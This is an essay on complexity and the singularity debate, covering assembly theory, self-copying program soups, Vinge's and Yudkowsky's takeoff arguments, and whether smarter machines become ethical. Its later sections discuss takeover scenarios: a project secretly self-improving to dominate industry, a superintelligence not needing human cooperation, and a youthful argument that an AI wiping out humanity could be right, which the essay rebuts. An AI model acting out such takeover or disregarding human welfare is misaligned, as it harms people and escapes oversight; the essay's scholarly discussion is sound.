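Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed with colleagues, starts from an object's assembly index, the smallest number of joins needed to make it from basic parts when the builder can reuse anything already made. The string TATATATA needs three joins: T and A make TA, two TAs make TATA, and two TATAs make the whole string. A string of eight different letters needs seven joins.

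A random string has a high assembly index as well as a high algorithmic complexity. Assembly theory therefore also counts copies, and an object that occurs only once adds nothing to the total. An intricate molecule might turn up once by luck, but billions of identical ones suggest that something is making them. In tests that Marshall, Cronin and colleagues published in 2021, only samples from living things contained molecules with an index above about 15.

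In 2024, Hector Zenil and colleagues argued that the theory's index is a version of methods long used in file compression, and that existing methods separated living from non-living samples at least as well. Kempes, Walker and colleagues replied that the index gives different results from those methods, and that the theory concerns how an object came to exist in many copies, not how briefly it can be described. Hazen and his colleagues raised a different objection in 2024, when they calculated indices for clusters of atoms in certain minerals and found some as high as those of large biological molecules.

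Even if the theory succeeds as a test for life, it would make a poor universal scale. No two brains have the same wiring and there is only one London, so under the rule about copies neither scores anything as a whole. Nor can anyone break a star down into a countable set of joins.

Nick Nielsen, writing in the Journal of Big History, hopes to combine different measures of complexity into a "complexity ladder", modelled on the distance ladder in astronomy, though he has not yet built one. Astronomers use one technique to find the distance to nearby stars and others for remote galaxies. They can join these techniques because some objects lie within range of two of them, and both should give the same distance. Nobody has shown that energy per gram, bits of function and assembly steps measure the same thing. Nielsen acknowledges that if life and culture are complex in really different ways, each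 should have its own measure, and then a history arranged by increasing complexity "falls apart".

### A wall and a random walk

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould agreed with most people that the most complex thing on Earth is more complex now than it was three billion years ago, but in *Full House* (1996) he denied that this showed any tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the simplest form that can live, so a lineage had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. Even if changes in both directions were equally likely, the range of complexity would extend upwards, just as a drunk staggering at random beside a wall tends to end up further from it. Meanwhile the typical organism hardly changes, and Gould pointed out that bacteria are still the most common form of life.

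Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum complexity, and at each step each lineage is equally likely to become one unit more or less complex, except that none can go below the minimum. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex is about 34 above it. After 10,000 steps, the figures are about 80 and 340. A chart of only the most complex lineages would show complexity rising throughout, though nothing was pushing it up.

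Chaisson's curve is a chart of this kind, since it follows the path that led to people and their machines. In the same issue of the Journal of Big History, Lowell Gustafson similarly complains that historians of the universe concentrate on this narrow path and overlook the many systems that died out, got stuck or became simpler.

The random walk does not produce acceleration, however. A hundred times as many steps raised the record only tenfold, so new records came more and more slowly. If the lineages also multiply, the record can rise at a steady rate. If each step also changes complexity by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, that steady rise becomes exponential. Someone who counts an organism's parts and someone who takes the logarithm of that number will rank organisms' complexity in the same order, but one may see an accelerating curve where the other sees a straight line. Whether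 complexity is accelerating therefore has no definite answer until people agree on a unit.

It is easier to test whether something drives complexity upwards. The biologist Daniel McShea set out several tests in 1994. If there is a drive, the simplest members of a group should tend to become more complex too. Lineages well above the minimum possible complexity, where that limit can't affect them, should also gain complexity more often than they lose it.

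Studies of whether evolution favours greater complexity have had mixed results. McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no bias towards greater complexity. Adamowicz and colleagues (2008) compared ancient crustaceans with living relatives, and in at least 10 of 12 pairs the living group had the more specialised set of limbs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. Some groups therefore seem to have had some kind of drive towards complexity, but nobody has shown one for life as a whole.

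Gould did not extend his argument to technology. He thought culture could move in a consistent direction because people pass on what they learn and borrow from one another. Engineers deliberately try to improve chips rather than changing them at random. That makes the progress of computers easier to explain, but it also means that progress has a different cause from whatever shaped the history of life.

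### Programs that copy themselves

All of these arguments rely on a history that happened once, but a computer can run a simulated history many times. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer with 131,072 "tapes", each holding 64 random bytes. In their simple programming language, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as moving along the tape or copying a byte, and nearly all the rest do nothing. In each round, the computer joins tapes in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and cuts it in half again. Because the program and its data share the same tape, programs can rewrite themselves and their partners, but nothing in the set-up rewards copying.

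In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup of tapes within 16,000 rounds. Random mutations, which changed 0.024 per cent of the bytes, were not necessary, since programs took over about as often without them. The copiers were usually not there from the start. When the team stopped runs after 128 rounds, a takeover had occurred in only 3 of 1,000, compared with 22 per cent of runs in which they had planted one hand-written copier at the start. The team concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

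To detect a takeover, the team needed a measure of complexity that gives noise a score of zero. They measured the variety of the individual bytes and subtracted the soup's compressed size per byte. Random bytes are varied but hardly compress, so the two values cancel out. A soup full of copies is varied and compresses very well, so it scores highly. But many copies of one useless random tape would score highly too. The measure really detects copying, which suited this experiment but wouldn't help anyone compare a cell with a city.

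*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work by Nils Barricelli, who had seen self-copying structures emerge from simple interacting elements, and Andrew Pargellis, who in 1996 described evolution among programs of randomly assembled instructions. The better-known artificial-life programs Tierra and Avida started with a self-copying program written by a person.

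*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that again included Agüera y Arcas, has since changed this account. It compared the interacting soup with tapes produced purely at random, using a test that could recognise a single copier before it spread.

| How the tapes arose | Average number tested before the first copier | Functional information of copying (bits) |
|---|---|---|
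| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 | – |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 | 24.8 |
| Random, with instructions half the time | 450,000 | 18.8 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 16.5 |

Interaction produced a copier about six times faster than drawing bytes blindly. But once the team made instructions more common, random tapes produced one far sooner than interaction did. Adding the value 64, which helps a program line up its copy with the original, made them more than 50 times as fast. Even slow random mutation, changing one byte in 200, produced a copier sooner than the soup did when the new bytes came from this last mixture. Interaction was essential only for spreading a copier through the soup once it had appeared.

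In the last column, which follows from the team's counts, functional information falls by 8 bits when the mixture of bytes changes, even though the function and programming language stay the same. A chemist's estimate of how unlikely the first living molecule was would likewise depend on what was in the water.

The material also affected whether copiers arose at all. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw them arise in a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. SUBLEQ can in principle compute anything the others can, and copiers spread well in it when the researchers planted them. But the shortest copier they managed to write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, that would be 200 bits of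 functional information, far too much to arise by chance. So the same description of copying fits all these languages, but the chance that copying will ever start differs enormously among them.

Agüera y Arcas gave the experiment a large role in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). According to Poggio Lab, the book presents intelligence as substrate-independent prediction, continuous from the first self-copying molecules to modern AI. Merger is supposed to link the two. Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), a lecture announcement, describes his view that digital life evolves mainly through small copiers joining into bigger ones rather than through random mutation and selection.

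The 2026 results weaken this considerably. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the copying steps that combined pieces from different sources, copiers still appeared, although they no longer took over. The team concluded that copiers in this system can arise without being built up from smaller parts. They still believe that living things make powerful use of recombination, but no longer consider the soup a good model of it.

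The book also connects these mergers to AI. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Antikythera's online edition, Agüera y Arcas starts from a list of eight major transitions by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, from the first enclosed molecules to human language. In such a transition, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as a whole. He adds farming, cities and industry, suggests that AI is next, and argues that transitions are coming faster because better learners make the next one more easily.

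All of his additions fall within roughly the last 12,000 years, so Kelly's objection to the milestone charts applies to them. They also stretch the definition, because city dwellers depend on the electricity grid, as he says, but still have children in separate families. The soup offers little support for an accelerating series. After the takeover, programs kept changing and competing, and in some runs several kinds coexisted, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not report a series of further leaps at ever shorter intervals. When they put all the Forth code on one long tape instead of many short ones, the copiers changed over time but tended to stay "broadly similar".

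## Can anything be forecast beyond greater-than-human intelligence?

Past trends help forecast the future only if whatever drove them keeps working in the same way. Vernor Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would break this continuity, so even a perfect record of earlier change would be a poor guide to what came next. Smart disagreed, and people who used the word "singularity" eventually split into separate camps over the question.

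### Vinge's wall

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) began with the speed of solving problems. Animals can adapt only as fast as natural selection tests changes on living bodies, but people can test plans in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that machines able to run such tests even faster would leave people as far behind as people had left other animals.

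Minds that merely run faster than ours might not make the future unknowable. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a sped-up humanlike mind and "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind. To explain the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Forecasting a world of strongly superhuman minds requires guessing what they will think of, which Vinge believed people couldn't do. Science fiction writers who took technology seriously had met this problem first, as "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in a collection of predictions from Elon University, Vinge said things beyond that point were "completely unknowable".

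Smart expected technological change to become effectively instantaneous to biological humans within 20 to 140 years, but he denied that later events had to be incomprehensible. If genes, brains and computers are all stages of STEM compression, superhuman machines should continue in the same direction. We could then forecast their general development without predicting their particular actions, just as a biologist can tell that a tadpole will become a frog without knowing where it will swim.

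In the same essay, Smart wrote that people who stayed biological couldn't meaningfully understand the computer-driven world. His two views are compatible if only the general direction is predictable, and Chou's notes on his 2003 talk do separate an "inevitable" part of the future from a "changeable" one. But the forecast then covers very little, since people could know that computation will become denser without knowing whether humans will still exist.

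For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't form abstract ideas at all, whereas people already reason about many kinds of mind, including ones that outperform them at particular tasks. In the mailing-list debate that followed, Hal Finney argued that even an insect's ignorance has limits. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, which amounts to a correct prediction about people with nets.

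Vinge conceded a good deal in his replies. He claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before, and said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he increasingly found a view like Hanson's plausible. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition, which people can imagine.

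By the last of the Stanford conferences, Vinge (2005) was forecasting events beyond the wall he had said would block prediction. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one.

### Two years, one year, six months

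In a message to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1996) based his early argument for a hard takeoff on the rule that computing power doubles every two years while people do the research. Suppose computers as capable as people take over the research, and each doubling still takes two years of thinking as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed becomes infinite after four years.

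These points lie on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), the kind of curve Moravec got when he assumed that computers did all the research. If the machines used each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling, the curve would reach infinity after 2.9 years.

Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that his recursive version of Moore's law would outrun any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. That was a mistake, because "two years of thinking per doubling" is already an assumption about difficulty. If each doubling needs r times as much thought as the one before, and the machines think twice as fast each time, then each interval is r/2 times the last.

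| r | Years between doublings | When speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | After 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | After 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | Never |

In 1998 Hanson supported the point by noting that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and far more people were designing computers, yet the doubling time had not fallen to match. He asked the list whether anyone had figures for the number of designers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues published some in 2020, finding that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Spread over 21 or 22 doublings, this makes r about 1.14.

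Hanson was right that the work gets harder, but on these figures it gets harder too slowly for his objection to succeed. With r at 1.14, Yudkowsky's series still reaches infinity in about 4.7 years. A stronger objection is that faster thinking can't shorten some of the work. Chip makers take months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips and years to build a factory. If such work takes up six months of every doubling, the intervals shrink towards six months but no further, and growth approaches an ordinary exponential.

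In 1998, Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had meant the argument as an illustration of feedback, not as a plausible scenario, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. But he was still just as confident in its conclusion. He thought that with a project the size of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a brain's, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

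In a letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted to the list, Yudkowsky (2001) called the shrinking intervals half-serious and explained how infinities entered the subject. Vinge had borrowed "singularity" from black holes, where physicists' models break down. Other people tried to use Moore's law to predict when his singularity would happen, and others, including Yudkowsky, speculated about runaway growth afterwards. Eventually, people applied the word to any graph that went to infinity, even the one for world population.

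### Three meanings of one word

Confusion over what "singularity" meant had wrecked the 1998 debate. Hanson wanted to examine Vinge's version because everyone else had a different one. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, so they should discuss what would happen on Earth. When Vinge then reduced his claim to two cautious sentences, Hanson gave up.

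Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, Smart |
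| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

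Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecaster contradicts Vinge by making any prediction at all, and also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should speed up sharply once the minds producing it run as fast as transistors.

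The example works, but smooth curves and an event horizon conflict less than it suggests. A curve can predict when superhuman machines will arrive without predicting what they will do next. Vinge used one this way when he based his dates on the trend in hardware. Whether smooth curves rule out an intelligence explosion depends on the curve. An exponential with a fixed doubling time does, but the hyperbola in Yudkowsky's own 1996 message is smooth and still reaches infinity in a finite time.

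The plainest conflict is between Vinge's strong claim and Yudkowsky's own, though Yudkowsky didn't spell it out. If nobody can know anything about what a superhuman mind would do, nobody can know that it would make itself smarter. Yudkowsky had illustrated Vinge's claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a beginner playing Deep Blue can predict the result without predicting a single move, a point Yudkowsky himself made about chess in 2008. The beginner can do this because they know the program's aim. If nobody knew a superhuman machine's goals, the same reasoning would show only that it would probably achieve them.

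Yudkowsky compared the runaway to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is below 1, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements, including itself. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so a field can have a lot of feedback without a runaway. Once k reaches 1, the total grows until something physical stops it.

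CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a related objection on its blog. Money in a savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, but nobody calls that a wealth explosion. Computing power has grown by about 60 per cent a year, roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, without changing the basic nature of human life. This is a good reason not to treat Moore's law as an explosion. It doesn't show what would happen if k rose above 1, because people designed the computers throughout that period.

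### A graph folded in on itself

Yudkowsky shared more with Smart than his classification suggests, because he too compared evolution, brains and machines without regard to what they were made of. He did so in "Optimization and the Singularity", a June 2008 blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He defined an optimisation process as one that hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. A working car is a small target, because shuffling its parts at random would almost never produce anything that could carry you to work. Natural selection produces cats and engineers produce cars, so both are optimisation processes.

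Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it produces. Natural selection makes a better cat, but the cat doesn't change how natural selection works. A few products of selection do change it. Sexual reproduction, for example, lets selection combine useful genes from different parents, and Yudkowsky thought that such changes mark off the great epochs of life. Human science builds on earlier science, but scientists still do it with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no part that had to stay fixed in this way.

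Yudkowsky described the result as folding a graph in on itself. A fixed optimiser's output might grow exponentially, because each discovery leads to others. If that output also began to set the optimiser's speed, growth would be proportional to the square of the output, and the output would become infinite at a finite date, as in Moravec's equations. All the data from before the change would fit an ordinary exponential, but anyone who extended that curve would badly underestimate later growth.

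Kurzweil and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. Kurzweil treated exponential growth as a feature of any evolutionary process, so he saw no reason to expect a break in the trend when intelligence moved from brains to machines. Yudkowsky thought such breaks were the important part of that history.

He admitted that the folded graph was a metaphor, good for qualitative predictions at best. It also holds only if improvements in intelligence do not become too hard to find. His evidence was that natural selection had turned apes into people under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an imaginary sceptic insists that brains must run into diminishing returns, and a believer replies that they have kept getting larger. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from the one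 lineage that produced people able to write about it, so it may not be typical. It also concerns how well natural selection can improve brains, which may differ from how well a brain can improve itself.

### Hanson asks for data

Hanson also expected a dramatic speed-up, estimating from his sequence of growth modes that the next big innovation would make the world economy double in about a month. Yudkowsky objected that the estimate stayed the same whether the innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He called this "sheer Kurzweilian thinking". He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years for the drugs, but saw no reason to expect one as long as a month for the AI. Hanson answered that he had made his forecast without knowing which innovation would come next, so their estimates did not necessarily conflict.

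Hanson then worked out what Yudkowsky's theory implied about the past. If changes to the optimiser matter most, growth should have jumped most with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson took five major events from the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. He judged that none belonged with the changes expected to raise growth most, and perhaps two with those expected to raise it next most. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and their writing did little to improve farming. The jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry also looked similar in size, although the theory seemed to imply that the jump with humans should be by far the largest.

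Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf that uses 10 per cent more energy than its rivals and hunts 20 per cent better will replace them, but the same prey may then support fewer wolves, even though the design is better. The point is fair, and biologists have similar trouble measuring complexity. But if the growth record can't count against the theory, it can't support it either, and Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data.

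Yudkowsky replied that he needed only a rough prediction. He thought growth would speed up gently only in a narrow range between a feedback loop that fizzles out and one that explodes. That range is narrow, however, only if thinking is the sole thing that takes time. In that case, the table of r values seems to support him, since only a value of exactly 2 gives steady growth. If each doubling also includes six months of factory work, every value below 2 ends in steady growth.

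That November the two men debated at length on their shared blog, by then mostly about whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve them until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

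Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how directly an optimiser's output feeds back into the optimiser. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky thought a better precedent was the first self-copying molecule, whose descendants took over the planet without competition. Hanson agreed that early life had been winner-takes-all, but pointed out that farming and industry were not, mainly because people could copy each other's methods. So the size of an AI project's lead would depend on how well it could keep its secrets, as well as on how fast its machines improved.

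Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which comparisons to trust. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson advised people to use concepts that a substantial community of researchers had already found useful, which for this subject meant mostly the economics of growth. This advice is sensible when the new case resembles the old ones. But economists tested their models on economies in which people did all the research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when people no longer do all of it.

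### The institute drops the word

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who belonged to rival schools, both spoke at the first annual Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006. MIRI published Yudkowsky's post on the three schools in September 2007, the month of the second summit. On his website, Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", and he advised readers to forget the word "singularity".

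The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the intelligence explosion argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people build a machine as intelligent as themselves by a method they can extend, they can then build a somewhat more intelligent one, which starts Good's feedback loop. The argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. It doesn't require history to have accelerated, and Chalmers was cautious about dates, allowing centuries for the first machine. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, he used "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably.

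In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute explicitly declined to assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends were exponential, or even that progress in AI would speed up. They argued instead from the advantages of software. For example, copying a program that has an expert's skills takes only moments, while training a second human expert takes decades. A program's designers can also edit it in ways that nobody can edit a brain.

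This meant the argument no longer depended on the milestone charts and their problems, but it also lost the charts' one attraction, their dates. The argument now depended on how strongly improvements in AI lead to further improvements, and in 2012 machines had done hardly any AI research from which to estimate this.

In December 2012 the institute also sold the Summit and the name "Singularity Institute" to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. When it published the Hanson debate as a book later that year, "Optimization and the Singularity" appeared as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

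### Machines that work on machines

One of Vinge's forecasts from 1998 has held up well. He thought that if programmers could build software only by conventional engineering, its effectiveness might grow with the logarithm of hardware power, with each doubling of hardware adding the same small amount. Then there would be no singularity. The sign to watch for was a turn to unpredictable, biological methods, and he suggested that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line, began to dominate AI research in 2012.

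Such networks now contribute to their own development. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. This is a weak form of the loop that Good described in 1965, since saving 1 per cent of the training time does very little to help find the next saving.

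Figures for broader use are larger but harder to trust. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude, the company's AI, for about 60 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive, up from 20 per cent. People are poor judges of such gains. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The trial used older tools on projects the programmers knew very well, so it is better evidence about self-assessment than about what later systems can do.

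METR tracks AI progress by the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. At that rate, it would have reached a little over three hours a year later. In February 2026, METR estimated a length of more than 14 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours.

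The curve had become steeper without an obvious break. That would be expected if AI were beginning to speed up AI research, but companies were also spending far more on computing power and had found better ways to train models to reason. Ideas were also leaking between companies, much as Hanson had expected. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one, free to download, four months later.

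A smooth curve so far is weaker evidence against a sudden jump than it seems. Suppose k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, rises slowly as machines take over more of the research. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total effect of each human idea by five. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by another ten, though the change in k is less than a quarter as large. None of these reports measures k, and a graph of task lengths can't show how close it is to 1.

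## Would more intelligent machines be more ethical by default?

A feedback loop that makes machines smarter could produce kind machines or ruthless ones, and after a hard takeoff people would have little time to find out which. John Smart was not very worried, because he thought that minds become more ethical as they become more capable and that machines would continue the trend. Improve the News, a site that lists people's claims about AI, quotes him as saying in 2003 that AIs "will be, must be, far more ethical than us" because they will learn so much better than people do.

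Chou's notes on Smart's Stanford talk that May record the same confidence and some caution. Smart expected machines to claim self-awareness around 2060, and he called this new intelligence "highly ethically constrained". But he thought safety and oversight would be a central concern in the decade before, and he asked his audience what control people would have over increasingly autonomous computers.

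The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Where Will Accelerating Change Take Us in 21C?* (2004) makes a milder version of this claim. It suggests that ethics, compassion and resilience may depend on physical intelligence, and calls them "statistically highly likely to emerge" in future networks if people use caution and common sense. It would take a run of brilliant, cruel machines to refute "highly likely", whereas one would be enough to refute "must be".

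Like Smart, J. Storrs Hall thought more intelligent machines would be more ethical. In *Beyond AI* (2007), he argued that people had become morally better because they had become smarter. He expected even smarter machines, free of humans' animal inheritance, to be wiser and more honest than their makers.

### Why a network might need ethics

Smart gave his reasons most fully in Centauri Dreams in 2021, where he wrote more about networks than about individual minds. The strongest form of his argument starts from the fact that the parts of a complex network can damage one another, so the network lasts only if something restrains them. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, and any one that multiplies without limit can kill the rest. Animals have therefore evolved ways for damaged cells to destroy themselves, and immune cells that seek out those that don't.

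Societies seem to have followed a similar course. Smart cited the sociologist Norbert Elias and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who both argued that people had become more restrained over the centuries. The criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates support this view. They show murders in Western Europe falling from more than 20 a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to between one and two in the twentieth century. Smart attributed the change to a largely hidden "network ethics and empathy" that grows with a network's complexity. If machines come to form the densest and fastest network, they should have the greatest need for such ethics and learn it soonest. He conceded that there was "little science today to prove or disprove" any of this.

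The fall in murders fits the argument about networks better than the one about learning ability, because Europe's courts, police and trade changed over those 600 years while European brains stayed much the same. Such institutions restrain people because nobody is stronger than everyone else put together. A machine that could defeat or outwit the rest of the network would not have the same reason to behave well.

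The cells of a body cooperate very well with one another but kill most of the bacteria that get in. A network of machines could likewise be considerate towards its own members and indifferent to people.

In practice Smart was more careful than his theory required. He described how the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev had been sending greetings to nearby stars by radio telescope since 1999. Zaitsev asked nobody's permission, because he believed that anyone able to receive the messages would be morally more advanced than people. Smart shared much of that belief, but he thought the most helpful position was the writer David Brin's, which was to hold an international debate before anyone sent messages.

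### Survivors, old brains and honey bees

Smart supported his view with a comparison to growing up. Adults are more predictable than children, and embryos fail far more often than adults, so he inferred that developing systems become more stable as they mature. A reader called Alex replied that this could be survivorship bias. If 40 of 100 embryos have a defect that kills them within weeks and the other 60 never fail, the failure rate drops from 40 per cent to zero although no embryo has become more stable. Smart answered that mature organisms also have better internal regulation, and his intuition was that this mattered more.

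The problem is worse for civilisations, because people know of only one, and it has survived so far. Its members would look back on a history of survival whether or not civilisations generally become safer as they grow.

Alex also doubted that complexity and stability go together. Teenage brains have more connections than adult ones and are less predictable, so the brain seems to become more stable by becoming simpler. Ecological networks are usually robust, but some depend on a single species. If honey bees disappeared, many plants and crops would disappear too.

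Alex also pointed out that after Rome fell, Western Europe took more than a thousand years to match what it had lost. Smart replied that the network had hardly fallen, since monks spread useful techniques, water wheels multiplied and science moved to the Middle East. But if progress anywhere counts as the network's progress, it is hard to imagine a collapse that would count against his view. The spread of water wheels is also evidence about technology and has little bearing on ethics.

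Smart's example of mass extinctions is a bigger problem for his case than he seems to have noticed. He observed that these events killed most species but destroyed very little of life's genetic diversity, and that new forms then multiplied quickly. A network can therefore benefit from a catastrophe that kills most of its members, so the network's success doesn't show that people would be safe among intelligent machines.

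Alex's best objection was that more intelligent minds might not converge on the same ethics. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs all evolved similar shapes because water resists their movement in the same way, and minds might converge on logic and mathematics for a similar reason. But the traits that animals find attractive in a mate, such as the peacock's tail, vary widely and look arbitrary. Smart's argument depends on ethics being more like those body shapes than like those traits, and he gave no way to tell which it is.

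### Yudkowsky changes his mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky held a view close to Smart's. He came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing one about, according to an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the same site, he reconstructs the argument he used in 1997.

The argument went roughly as follows. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that life has any meaning. If it has none, building a superintelligence is no better or worse than not building one, so that possibility doesn't affect the choice. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning and try to discover it. Philosophers had failed to do so for 2,500 years, so people needed a superintelligence to do it. If that machine then wiped out humanity, either this would be the right thing to do or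 nothing would be right or wrong.

The last step leaves out a third case, in which wiping out humanity is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky missed this case because he thought any mind able to work out what it should do would be compelled to do it.

He knew the standard objection, from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In 1740 Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "This drug relieves pain" doesn't imply "you ought to give her the drug" unless you add that people ought to relieve pain, which is another "ought". By the same reasoning, a machine could learn exactly how many people would starve if it covered their farmland with solar panels, and that fact alone would not give it a reason not to.

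Yudkowsky had an ingenious reply to the argument that facts cannot produce values. Similar reasoning would prove that nothing exists, because every cause needs an earlier cause. Since things do exist, he suspected that both arguments failed for reasons beyond human understanding, and he left the question to the superintelligence. But our failure to understand why anything exists is not evidence that facts can produce values.

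By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something engineers had to build. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) compared the task to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. For AI, the equivalent of the engineer's assumption was that it would go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours and have technology so advanced that it no longer needed human cooperation. That assumption removes the mutual dependence that Smart's networks rely on.

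He also rejected the danger shown in films, arguing that selfishness and the tendency to abuse power are products of human evolution, so an AI would not have them unless something put them there. He did not want programmers to write long lists of forbidden acts either. The part of the problem specific to Friendly AI was to build a machine motivated to learn what is good, so that it would correct its programmers' mistakes instead of preserving them.

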